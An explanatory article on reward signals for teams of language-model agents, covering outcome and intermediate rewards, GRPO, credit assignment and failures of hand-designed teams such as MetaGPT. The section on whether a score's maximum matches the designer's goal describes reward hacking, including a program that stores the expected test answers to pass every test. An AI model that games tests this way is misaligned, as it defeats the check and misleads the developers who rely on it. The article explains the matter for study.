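# Reward signals for systems of language-model agents: missing, self-evaluated and outcome-only rewards compared with intermediate rewards

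## What is a reward signal in a system of language-model agents?

A reward signal is a number that measures how well an AI system did at a task. A procedure then uses that number to change the system. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program makes many attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the behaviour that scored well. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have used reinforcement learning since the early 2020s to make models follow instructions and solve mathematics and coding problems.

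Many language models are now used in multi-agent systems, where several agents pass messages or files to one another to complete one task. An agent is a language model with a role, an input and often tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code; its outputs are its actions. The agents may exchange dozens of messages before they produce a result, so the designer has to decide which messages to score and what to change in the system afterwards. Some systems have no reward, some let the agents score themselves, and some score only the final result. In *ReSo*, Zhou, Geng and colleagues (2025) criticised all three designs and proposed scoring the intermediate steps.

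### One run, from request to score

Suppose a user asks a team of three agents for a program that finds the median of a list of numbers. The planner writes a plan to sort the list and return the middle number. The coder turns the plan into Python. The checker reads the program and points out that a list of even length has two middle numbers, so the coder revises the program and submits it. This whole attempt, including every message, tool call and result, is a run, also called a "trajectory" or "rollout" in many papers.

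Another run on the same request may go differently, because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and usually draws each token at random according to a set of probabilities. An agent's policy is the rule that turns its input into those probabilities. The policy depends on the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) and on the prompt (the written instructions that give the agent its role).

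Three agents can share one model. *UnityMAS-O* (Chen et al., 2026) presents a training framework in which the designer chooses whether each agent has its own model or several agents share one. If the coder and planner share a model, an update based on the coder's work also changes the planner. Sharing lowered the peak score only slightly in one test, on questions that require facts from more than one document. A search team with a single shared model peaked at 0.522 out of 1, compared with 0.529 for the same team with four separate models of that size, though the team with the shared model took slightly longer to reach its peak.

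The median program still needs a score. If it passes nine of the user's ten tests, the reward might be 0.9, or it might be 0 if only a program that passes every test counts. A test suite is a verifier, a check that sits outside the agents. Other verifiers include answer checkers and theorem provers, which *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) groups with unit tests as deterministic, meaning that the same output always gets the same verdict. No such check exists for an essay or a piece of advice, so developers often train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how good an output is. The checker in the example is a member of the team rather than a verifier or a reward model, so if its opinion served as the reward, the team would be scoring its own work.

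A plan is harder to score than a program because nobody can run it. In *CoRe-Code* (2026), the planner writes several plans for one problem, the coder writes programs from them, and each plan's score is the accuracy of the resulting code. Only the planner's weights change at this stage.

Chen and colleagues trained a team much like the one in the example. It has a planner, a coder and a "reflector" that writes feedback after a tool has run the tests, and it gets up to three rounds. If the programs from the three rounds pass 60%, 90% and 100% of the tests, the planner and coder receive 0.6 for the first round. The reflector then receives 0.3, the size of the improvement, for the feedback that led to the second program, and the planner and coder receive 0.3 for acting on it. All three receive 0.1 for the last improvement in the same way. With three models of 4 billion weights each, training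 on these rewards raised the share of unseen problems on which the final program passed every test from 25.5% to 68.6%. With models of 8 billion weights, the share rose from 29.0% to 73.8%. The second figure in each pair is the team's best result at any point in training, so it somewhat overstates the team's performance. Both comparisons are with the untrained team, so they don't show how much of the gain a single score for the final program would have produced.

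### From a score to an update

A reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one. Training methods therefore compare each reward with a baseline, and the difference is the advantage: positive if the attempt did better than the baseline, negative if it did worse. The sign sets the direction of the update and the size sets its strength. One older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to estimate the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does without that network. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts, and much of the work on training agents now builds on it. GRPO has the model attempt the same prompt several times and uses the group's own average as the baseline:

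A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here r is the reward of one attempt and A is its advantage. Suppose the median team makes four attempts, and one passes all the tests while three fail. The rewards are then 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. Their standard deviation, which measures how far they spread around the mean, is the square root of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4, or about 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the successful attempt more probable and the text of the other three less probable.

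If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls such groups silent and gives their probability as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and G is the number of attempts. For a team that succeeds a quarter of the time and tries four times, the probability is 32%. The paper puts the figure at 44% for groups of eight on a collection of about 215,000 mathematics problems with known success rates. Larger groups are silent less often, but in a multi-agent system each added attempt is a full run by the whole team. To get 95% of the learning signal that unlimited attempts would yield, a problem that the model solves half the time needs 11 attempts, and one that it solves one time in twenty needs 69.

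Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Doing so gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves, so a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, which would leave advantages of 0.75 and −0.25 in the example. But according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, omitting it also reduces the influence of problems with many wrong answers and a few right ones, from which the model may have the most to learn. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward and samples more.

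When GRPO trains an agent on long runs, it assigns each run's advantage to every token the agent produced in that run, skipping only text from outside, such as search results. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this rule for a single agent, in a version without the division. If a designer extends the rule to the median team, the sound plan and a pointless comment by the checker both receive +1.73.

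### What the reward changes

GRPO changes a model's weights, but a reward can also be used to change other parts of a system. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for improving agent workflows, separates what a method changes from the evidence that guides the change. For example, the same ten tests could be used to retrain the coder or to rewrite its instructions.

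In *MAS-PromptBench*, Bai and Shi (2026) kept the models' weights fixed and had an optimiser rewrite each agent's prompt in turn, using the whole system's score and a record of what that agent had done. The best configuration gained 24 percentage points over its original prompts and the worst lost 16, so an unambiguous score did not guarantee an improvement. Larger teams were harder to improve, since each added agent multiplies the number of possible combinations of prompts.

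A reward can also change which agents communicate with each other. *TCP-MCP* (2026) describes a search over prompts and communication links together, on the grounds that the best prompt for an agent depends on which messages it receives. The search weighs accuracy against the number of tokens the agents use and the complexity of their connections.

The last possibility is to change which agent gets which subtask, and this is all the reward in *ReSo* changes. The system keeps a running average of each agent's scores and uses it to assign subtasks, but the agents' language models stay the same. Zhou and colleagues separately trained the component that splits a task into subtasks to imitate examples. "Optimisation" in their paper therefore mostly means choosing the right agent rather than retraining the team.

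### Missing, self-evaluated, outcome-only and intermediate rewards

A system has a missing reward if no score feeds back into it, so nothing in it adjusts automatically. MetaGPT, an early and influential framework, is the usual example. Its agents follow standard operating procedures that people wrote in advance, and Bai and Shi list it among the frameworks that still depend on hand-written prompts. People can measure how well such a system does and then edit it themselves.

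A self-evaluated reward is a score that comes from the agents being improved, through their judgments, their votes or a measure of their confidence. In DyLAN, agents rate one another, and the ratings determine how the team changes. An outcome-only reward is a single score for the final result of a run, with no scores for the individual steps. MAGRPO, a method for training teams, gives this kind of reward to the team as a whole. An intermediate reward scores a step, message, tool call or subtask within the run. ReSo scores the answer to each subtask, and Chen and colleagues' team of coding agents receives a score after each round.

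Zhou and colleagues criticise the first three designs in one sentence of the introduction to *ReSo*, which appeared in November 2025 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. Listing four weaknesses of existing multi-agent systems, they write that rewards are either absent, self-evaluated or based on the outcome alone, "resulting in poorly defined optimization objectives". Under related work, they briefly add that current methods for optimising teams often lack reliable, fine-grained rewards and rely on final outputs or self-generated scores. That passage leaves out systems with no reward, which they fault for rigid roles and for assuming that the designer already knows what each agent can do. They neither define "poorly defined" nor formally argue for the claim, so the sentence in the introduction is best read as a motivation for their design.

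It also treats some categories that can overlap as alternatives. "Self-evaluated" describes where a score comes from, while "outcome-only" and "intermediate" describe what it applies to. If the median team's only reward is the checker's mark out of ten for the finished program, that reward is both self-evaluated and outcome-only.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) classifies rewards more finely, into eight families. The right-hand column of the table below relates these families to the four types. Missing rewards have no row because the survey is about systems that learn from a reward.

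| Family | What receives a score | Usual source of the score | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared outcome | The team, at the end | A verifier or known answer | Outcome-only |
| Individual agent | Each agent, at the end | That agent's own result | Final, but separate for each agent |
| Role-specific | Each role, at the end or each turn | A rubric for the role | Final or intermediate |
| Process | Each step or turn | A trained step-scoring model or a rule of thumb | Intermediate |
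| Tool use | Each tool call | The result of running the tool | Intermediate |
| Debate or judge | Each message or turn | A judging model or the debate's resolution | Intermediate; also self-evaluated if the judge is on the team |
| Orchestration | Each decision by the coordinating agent | Measures of the system, such as speed | Intermediate |
| Hybrid | A mixture | A weighted combination of the others | Several at once |

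The families overlap, and Zhang calls the hybrid the default in practice. Of the 84 works in the survey's collection, 15 are labelled hybrid, 10 are labelled shared-outcome, and 33 have no reward label. Zhang selected the works by hand, so these counts are only a rough guide to the field. Some hybrids are very simple. In two of the search teams that Chen and colleagues trained, every agent receives the score of the final answer plus a penalty if its own output breaks the required format. For a single agent, *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) combines step scores from subject-specific verifiers with a right-or-wrong score for the final answer.

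The mixture can also change during training. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trained a coordinating agent that can split a task among up to 100 others. As Zhang reports, its reward is the quality of the final result plus two weighted bonuses, one for real speed gains from parallel work and one for making sure the agents it starts finish. The bonuses encourage the coordinator to try dividing up the work, which it might otherwise never learn to do. They also give it an incentive to start agents that contribute nothing, and Moonshot lowers both weights to zero as training proceeds so that the coordinator is eventually rewarded only for the result.

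## What makes an optimisation target well defined?

When a reward changes during training, as Moonshot's did, it may be unclear what the training maximises. Reinforcement learning has a standard way to write down an objective, so this section starts there.

### The team's objective

For a team of n agents, the objective is

J(π₁, …, πₙ) = E[R(run)]

Here π₁ to πₙ are the policies of the n agents, and R is the reward function, which turns a complete run into a number. E is the expectation, the average over all the runs the team could produce, weighted by probability. Runs vary with the choice of task, the agents' random choice of tokens and anything unpredictable in their tools. If the team gets 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 for any other, and it succeeds a quarter of the time, then J is 0.25. The best set of policies maximises J.

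J depends on all the policies together, so how much J rises when one policy improves depends on the others. Suppose the planner writes a sound plan with probability p, the coder turns a sound plan into a correct program with probability q, and an unsound plan never works. Then J = pq. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.05 to J if q is 0.5, but 0.09 if q is 0.9.

The agents also see different information. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) describes a team that shares its task brief and approved facts but keeps each role's scratchpad private, so that one agent's wrong guesses don't mislead the rest. Researchers model such a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. A Markov decision process describes an agent that acts step by step, where each action can change the state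 of the world and earn a reward. "Partially observable" means the agent sees only part of that state. "Decentralised" means that several agents each act on their own history of observations, while the reward depends on what all of them do.

*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) applies this model to language-model teams. An agent's history holds the prompts and messages it has received and the outputs it has written. The objective is the sum of the rewards from every turn, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the factor is 1 and only the final turn earns a reward, the sum is a single score for the result.

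A clear objective can still be very hard to maximise. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that deciding whether even two agents with partial views can reach a given total reward is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. In the worst case, an exact method most likely needs doubly exponential time, compared with exponential time for one agent with a partial view. Training therefore aims to improve policies and rarely finds optimal ones.

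### Four tests

The literature has no standard checklist for a well-defined target. Zhou and colleagues' phrase "poorly defined" could mean at least four different things, and a separate test can check for each:

1. Does a score exist?
2. Does it stay fixed while the policies change?
3. Does its maximum agree with what the designer wants?
4. Can each agent's contribution be recovered from it?

The median team fails the first test if nobody runs its programs and its agents only follow fixed instructions. Without a reward R, there is no objective J, so the system cannot distinguish a good planning prompt from a bad one.

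### Does the score stay fixed?

Suppose the median team's only reward is the checker's mark out of ten, and the checker and the coder share a model. The checker gives a program a mark of 6. Training then changes the shared model, and the updated checker gives the same program a 9, so the reward has gone up although the program is no better.

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studied rewards that depend on the policy. They distinguish an optimal policy, which earns the most after the reward has adjusted to it, from a stable policy, which is the best response to the rewards that it produces itself. If the environment and the reward are fixed, the two are the same. If they respond to the policy, the two can differ, as a case with one state and two actions shows. A policy picks action a with probability θ and action b otherwise, and the rewards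 are

r(a) = 1/2 − εθ

r(b) = 1/2 + εθ

where ε is a positive number below 1/4. Take ε = 0.2. A policy that picks a a quarter of the time earns 0.45 for a and 0.55 for b, which averages 0.525, the highest average available. But b now pays more than a, so retraining shifts the policy towards b. It stops only when the policy always picks b, at which point both actions pay 0.5. Each update favoured the better-paid action, yet the average reward fell from 0.525 to 0.5.

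A moving score can thus leave a team with two targets: the policy that would score highest and the policy that retraining settles on. Mandal and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable policy if the environment responds weakly and smoothly enough and the objective includes a suitable penalty term. If the environment responds drastically, a stable policy may not exist. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) bounds the distance between the stable and optimal policies in one class of problems. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier methods for pursuing only the stable policy and looks for an algorithm that reaches the optimal one.

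In some training methods for language models, the score for the same answer changes during training by design. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. An answer with probability 0.5 scores −0.69. If an update raises its probability to 0.8, the same answer scores −0.22 in the next round. Training on the agents' majority vote has a similar problem, because the majority can change as the agents do.

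A designer can keep the scoring consistent by using a frozen copy of the model as the judge. In *What Is Missing*, Stranges and Yang (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights, using either a frozen copy or the model in training as the judge. The judge described what each answer lacked, and a formula turned the description into a score. The training loss fell by 0.0059 with the frozen judge and by 0.0033 with the changing one. Stranges and Yang hypothesise that the changing judge created a moving target. The loss measures how well the model fits the judge's preferences, so the comparison doesn't establish which model gave better answers.

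The team's optimisation target stays fixed when an agent's teammates change. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) points out that each agent's environment shifts as the others learn, so a reward that suits today's teammates may fail later. In the formula J = pq, the same plan becomes more valuable when the coder improves. This makes the planner's learning problem harder, but the rule for scoring a run stays the same, and so does J as a function of all the policies. Moonshot's reward is also easier to define than a changing judge, because it ends on a fixed target.

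### Does the maximum agree with what the designer wants?

Ten unchanging tests give the median team a fixed score, but a program could score 1 by storing the ten expected answers and returning nothing for any other list. A program that actually computes medians but has one small bug might score 0.9 and be far more useful. Storing the answers is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward (the proxy) without achieving, or while harming, what the designer wants (the true reward).

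Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when a proxy allows this. Let J₁ be the expected proxy reward and J₂ the expected true reward. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Otherwise, they are unhackable on that set.

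Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 but is worth twice as much. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot must either clean a room or leave it, with nothing in between, because no choice of rooms then scores higher on the proxy than another choice while being worth less.

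The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic on half of all days, and does nothing else, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, averages 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if the available policies include every small variation on some random policy, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

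Skalse and colleagues showed that when a designer chooses from a finite set of policies, such as a fixed pool of agents or prompts, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their proof needed. A policy's visit counts record how often it is expected to take each action in each state, and the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order or all equal, so no such proxy exists. Even when the condition holds, the theorem does not guarantee that the proxy a designer chooses is unhackable.

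Skalse and colleagues' definition compares how the proxy and true rewards rank all the policies, which is stricter than asking whether their maxima agree. They chose it because training often stops short of the maximum, and a misranked pair of policies anywhere along the way could matter. They concede that it may be too strict, because a policy with a poor proxy score and a very high true reward makes the two rewards hackable even if training would never come across that policy. They also stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking.

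*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking more loosely. The proxy and the true reward must be correlated under a base policy, and hacking occurs only when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. Suppose the median team starts with a true success rate of 25%. If training on the ten tests lowers that rate to 20%, the team has hacked the reward. Raising it to 40% would not count as hacking, even if a policy with a worse test score would have reached 60%. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes this definition as less strict than the earlier one.

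Researchers disagree about whether reward hacking is inevitable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls it "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks", meaning that a score always compresses a richer goal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) replies that compression alone does not make hacking inevitable, since a single number can capture exactly the ranking a task needs. The danger arises when a score omits or misjudges something important and an optimiser can exploit the error. The second position fits the formal results better, because a proxy that ranks every policy correctly cannot be hacked, however simple it is.

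A proxy can also become too inaccurate during training, even if the scoring rule doesn't change, because the model may start producing new kinds of answers that the rule overrates. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked for this by comparing a judge's scores with an answer key on all 25,600 answers that a small model produced in each training run. The judge's stated probabilities differed from the true success rate by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge, and its average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy. This check requires an answer key, which many tasks lack.

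Splitting a reward among agents can also introduce a mismatch. In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, Su and Wu (2026) write a team's reward as the average of separate rewards for its members. They prove that separate agents can learn from fewer examples when the subtasks are independent. Forcing that split on a task with dependent parts changes the target, and they measure the mismatch as the difference between the original reward function and the split one. Suppose the median team gets half its reward for a sound plan and half for a correct program. A team that always plans well but never writes a working program averages 0.5. A team that succeeds at both 40% of the time and fails at both otherwise averages 0.4, even though it is the only one that ever gives the user a working program.

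### Can each agent's contribution be recovered?

The median team may have a fixed and accurate reward, yet a score of 1 doesn't reveal whether the checker's comment helped. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, defines the contribution of an action as a comparison:

Δ = E[R(run with a) − R(run with a′)]

Here a is the action that an agent took, and a′ is an alternative from a set that the researcher specifies. Both runs start from the same state and use the same policies for later actions, the same length limit, the same verifier and the same treatment of chance.

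The survey's first proposition gives the conditions under which an experiment can measure Δ. The researcher restores the exact state before the action, runs one branch with a and another with a′, and averages the difference in reward over many repetitions. Both actions must be possible in that state and have the same meaning in every repetition. Since the branches start from the same state and follow the same rules after the action, the swapped action is the only systematic difference between them, so the average is an unbiased estimate of Δ.

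For example, a researcher could rerun the median team from just before the planner's message, eight times with a plan that covers lists of even length and eight times with a plan that omits them. If six runs succeed with the first plan and two with the second, the estimated contribution is 6/8 − 2/8 = 0.5. This estimate would be close to zero if the checker always caught the omission, and it might be larger if the alternative were a blank message. A contribution therefore depends on the alternative it is compared with and on what the teammates do next.

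The second proposition concerns a researcher who has only the text history, the actions and the rewards. Suppose a hidden coin decides whether the planner sends message 1 or message 0. It sends 1 on heads and 0 on tails, the text before the message is always the same, and the team always receives a reward of 1. The log shows each message about half the time and success every time. Two different worlds would produce this log:

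| Coin | Message sent | Reward received | World A: reward if the planner had sent the other message | World B: reward if the planner had sent the other message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A, sending 1 instead of 0 gains 1 on heads and nothing on tails, so its average effect is +1/2. In world B, it gains nothing on heads and loses 1 on tails, so its average effect is −1/2. Both worlds would give the same log even after a million more runs, so without further information no method can determine even whether message 1 helps or harms. Restoring the state, including the coin, and sending the other message would settle the question.

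A team can still learn from a shared reward. If an agent picks its messages at random, with probabilities that depend only on the input it has seen, its choices work like a randomised trial. Over enough runs, messages that help will tend to precede higher rewards. The coin prevents this because it determines the message and is also related to what the other message would have achieved. Logged data can identify a contribution if accounting for the recorded state removes any such link and both actions sometimes occur in that state. Otherwise, according to Zhang, a model's judgment of who contributed is only a prediction until someone checks it against a real intervention. Later methods for dividing rewards differ mainly in how close they come to that standard.

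Feeding earlier text back into a model doesn't always restore its exact state, though many methods assume it does. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, tested this assumption on single models solving school mathematics problems. At points where a model had nearly chosen a different token, Matteson swapped the token and compared continuing from saved internal state with re-feeding the text. In the main test, the two methods gave different signs (positive, negative or zero) for the token's effect at 33.8% of the eligible points, compared with 15.1% for two identical runs from saved state. Most of the differences involved an estimate of zero, and only 3.9% of the points under re-feeding switched between positive and negative. Averages over many tokens were largely unaffected. The differences vanished when Matteson used arithmetic routines whose results don't depend on how the computer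 groups its work. Those routines affect only the model, so if an agent has edited a file or sent a web request, the researcher also has to restore whatever that changed.

### Undefined and uninformative targets

A target is undefined if the system has no rule for comparing two sets of policies, or if the rule changes and nobody has specified which version counts. A target is uninformative if the rule is clear but the scores from actual runs don't show how to improve the policies. For example, when every attempt in a GRPO group fails, J still has a definite value, but the scores don't show what to change. Coarse scores have a similar effect. When Stranges and Yang had a model rate answers from 1 to 10, 42.78% of the pairs they compared were tied. Their alternative score, computed from the description of what was missing, produced ties only 2.00% of the time.

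A constant reward is the extreme case of an uninformative target. It is defined, never changes and cannot be hacked under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but it scores every policy equally. A reward consistent with the designer's goals is therefore of little use unless it also separates good runs from bad ones. More attempts, easier tasks or finer scores can help when a target is uninformative, but an undefined target requires deciding what to measure.

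| Test | Example of failure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Does a score exist? | The median team follows fixed instructions and nobody scores its programs | A quantity to maximise |
| Does it stay fixed while the policies change? | The checker's mark for the same program rises from 6 to 9 after training | A single standard for comparing policies before and after training |
| Does its maximum agree with what the designer wants? | A program with ten stored answers passes all ten tests | A match between a high score and a good result |
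| Can each agent's contribution be recovered from it? | A hidden coin picks the planner's message, and the reward is always 1 | A way to tell whether the message helped or harmed |

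## What guides a system that has no reward?

When no score feeds back into a team of agents, people decide how the team works and when to change it. Several well-known systems from 2023 work this way. Zhou and colleagues classify four of them (CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev) as predefined cooperation, meaning that designers set the roles and interactions before the agents start work.

### How MetaGPT builds a program

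Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, modelled their team on a software company. Each agent's prompt gives it a job, a goal and some constraints. A request such as "Create a brick breaker game" passes through five jobs in a fixed order:

1. The product manager writes a requirements document, which includes user stories and a list of requirements.
2. The architect turns the requirements into a list of files, data structures and interfaces.
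3. The project manager divides the files into tasks.
4. The engineer writes the code.
5. The quality assurance engineer writes tests and reviews the code for bugs.

The agents exchange documents in set formats rather than chatting. Each agent posts its documents to a shared pool, reads only the kinds of document its job requires, and starts once everything it depends on has arrived. The engineer agent also writes and runs its own tests, and repairs the code until the tests pass or it has retried three times.

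The team uses the results of those tests only to change the program. It begins its next project with the same roles, prompts and models, which Hong and colleagues list as a limitation. They also explored a version in which the agents summarise feedback from past projects and rewrite the constraints in their own prompts before the next one. That version adjusts itself without a numerical score, so it sits somewhere between a missing reward and a self-evaluated one. Even in the standard version, only the team lacks a reward, because OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to train GPT-4, the main model in these experiments.

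The other three systems rely on conversation. In CAMEL, agents play different roles and work through a task by talking to each other. Hong and colleagues warn that such conversations can get stuck in repeated instructions or endless loops of messages, so someone has to write a rule for when to stop. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoGen, now called AG2, as a toolkit that lets developers build their own conversation patterns and stopping rules. ChatDev is another simulated software company, in which pairs of agents discuss each part of the design, coding and testing.

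### Is the target absent, or in the designer's head?

MetaGPT improved during its development because researchers watched how it performed and changed it, doing by hand what a training algorithm does with a reward. In the first versions, the reviewing agents overlooked errors, so Hong and colleagues added the step in which the engineer agent runs its code. This step raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 4.2 percentage points on one set of short programming exercises and by 5.4 on another. On larger projects, it reduced the average number of corrections a person had to make from 2.25 to 0.83.

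People can compare far fewer versions of a system than an algorithm can, and they often have little evidence to go on. Hong and colleagues tested whether the roles were useful by removing some of them and averaging the results over two tasks. People rated each program from 1 (it doesn't work) to 4 (flawless). An engineer working alone scored 1.0 and needed 10 corrections, while a team with all the roles except quality assurance scored 4.0 and needed 2.5.

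The teams of three are harder to rank. An engineer, a product manager and an architect scored 2.5 and needed 4.0 corrections. With a project manager in place of the architect, the team scored 2.0 but needed only 3.5 corrections. Which team is better depends on how many corrections half a point is worth, which the paper doesn't specify. The designers had several measures of success and no written rule for combining them, so it is fair to call their target "poorly defined".

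A designer who commits to a single benchmark and keeps whichever version of the system scores highest has a well-defined target, even if a person makes every change. So a system without a reward has no target while it runs, but its designer may have a precise target, a vague one or several that conflict.

The system's instructions also contain some of the designer's judgment. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) identifies three places where human judgment can enter a team: the specifications of tasks and roles, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for deciding that the work is complete. In MetaGPT these correspond to the role prompts, the document formats and the engineer's testing rule. These instructions describe how to do the work but don't measure how well it was done, so an agent can follow all of them and still produce a poor game.

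### How hand-designed teams fail

Cemri and colleagues studied failures in seven systems, including MetaGPT, ChatDev and AG2, with the help of six expert annotators. The researchers first read 150 records of runs closely and listed 14 kinds of failure, refining the definitions until annotators agreed well on how to apply them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). They then used a language model to apply the list to 1,642 records. The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, but these rates can't be used to rank them because the tasks differed between systems.

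| Category | Share of failures | Most common failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%); not knowing when to stop (12.4%); disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%); drifting off the task (7.4%); not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%); checking partly or not at all (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

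These shares may not carry over to other kinds of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in each system behind the list have a common coordinator and workspace. It argues that some of the failures, including repeating steps, the most common one in the table, don't arise in teams whose members each keep their own context.

Cemri and colleagues looked only at teams, so their results can't show whether a single agent would have done better. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison. It tested single agents and four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their outputs. The other three used a central coordinator, discussion among equals, or both. Prompts, tools and the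 total reasoning budget were the same throughout, so each agent in a larger team had a smaller budget. The table gives the single agents' average score and the relative change from that score for the worst and best kinds of team.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% |
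| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −2.1% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −39.1% |

The average change across all the teams was −0.3%, but this hides differences between tasks. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team with a coordinator split this work among three agents. One researched the recipe and another checked the inventory, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's job was necessary. Financial analysis is easier to divide because one agent can read company filings while others follow the news or study a merger's effect on operations.

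Kim and colleagues also suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The evidence for that threshold is weaker than the evidence for the contrast between PlanCraft and Finance Agent. The threshold depends on a statistical interaction between the single agent's score and the size of the team, and this interaction was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. In Workbench, one kind of team still scored slightly higher than a single agent, although single agents solved 62.9% of the tasks. The researchers also didn't tune the prompts for each model, so better-tuned teams might have scored differently.

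### Does the missing reward explain the failures?

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, some teams gained 80% and others lost 70%. None of them learned from a reward, so its absence can't explain the difference. Cemri and colleagues didn't compare teams with and without a reward either. They list ways that runs went wrong, but several causes other than a missing reward could produce the same failures.

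One explanation is that the models were too weak. On five software projects, MetaGPT's programs averaged 3.8 out of 4 with GPT-4, 2.8 with GPT-3.5 and 1.4 with DeepSeek Coder, a smaller open model. Cemri and colleagues also found more failures with weaker open models. But they raised ChatDev's success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25% to 40.6% by redesigning the team of agents without changing the model, so the model can't have been the whole problem.

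There is better evidence for poor division of work. Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, built LATTE, a system in which five agents share a chart of subtasks. The chart records how the subtasks depend on one another, who is working on each and which are finished. Agents can propose new subtasks as they discover them, idle agents can claim work, and a lead agent can reassign a stalled subtask. The researchers compared LATTE with other teams of five on data analysis, debugging and extending a software library. All the teams used the same two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without further training. LATTE averaged 79.7%, compared with 33.9% for MetaGPT's code from 2023.

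MetaGPT and LATTE differ in many ways, so a more informative comparison is between LATTE and a version of it whose chart the agents couldn't change after the planning stage. That version averaged 57.6%. Fixing the division of work in advance lowered scores only when the plan needed to change. On debugging, which turns up work that nobody could have planned for, the fixed version scored 44% and the full system scored 100%. On the library task, where the agents knew from the start which functions they had to write, both versions scored 40%.

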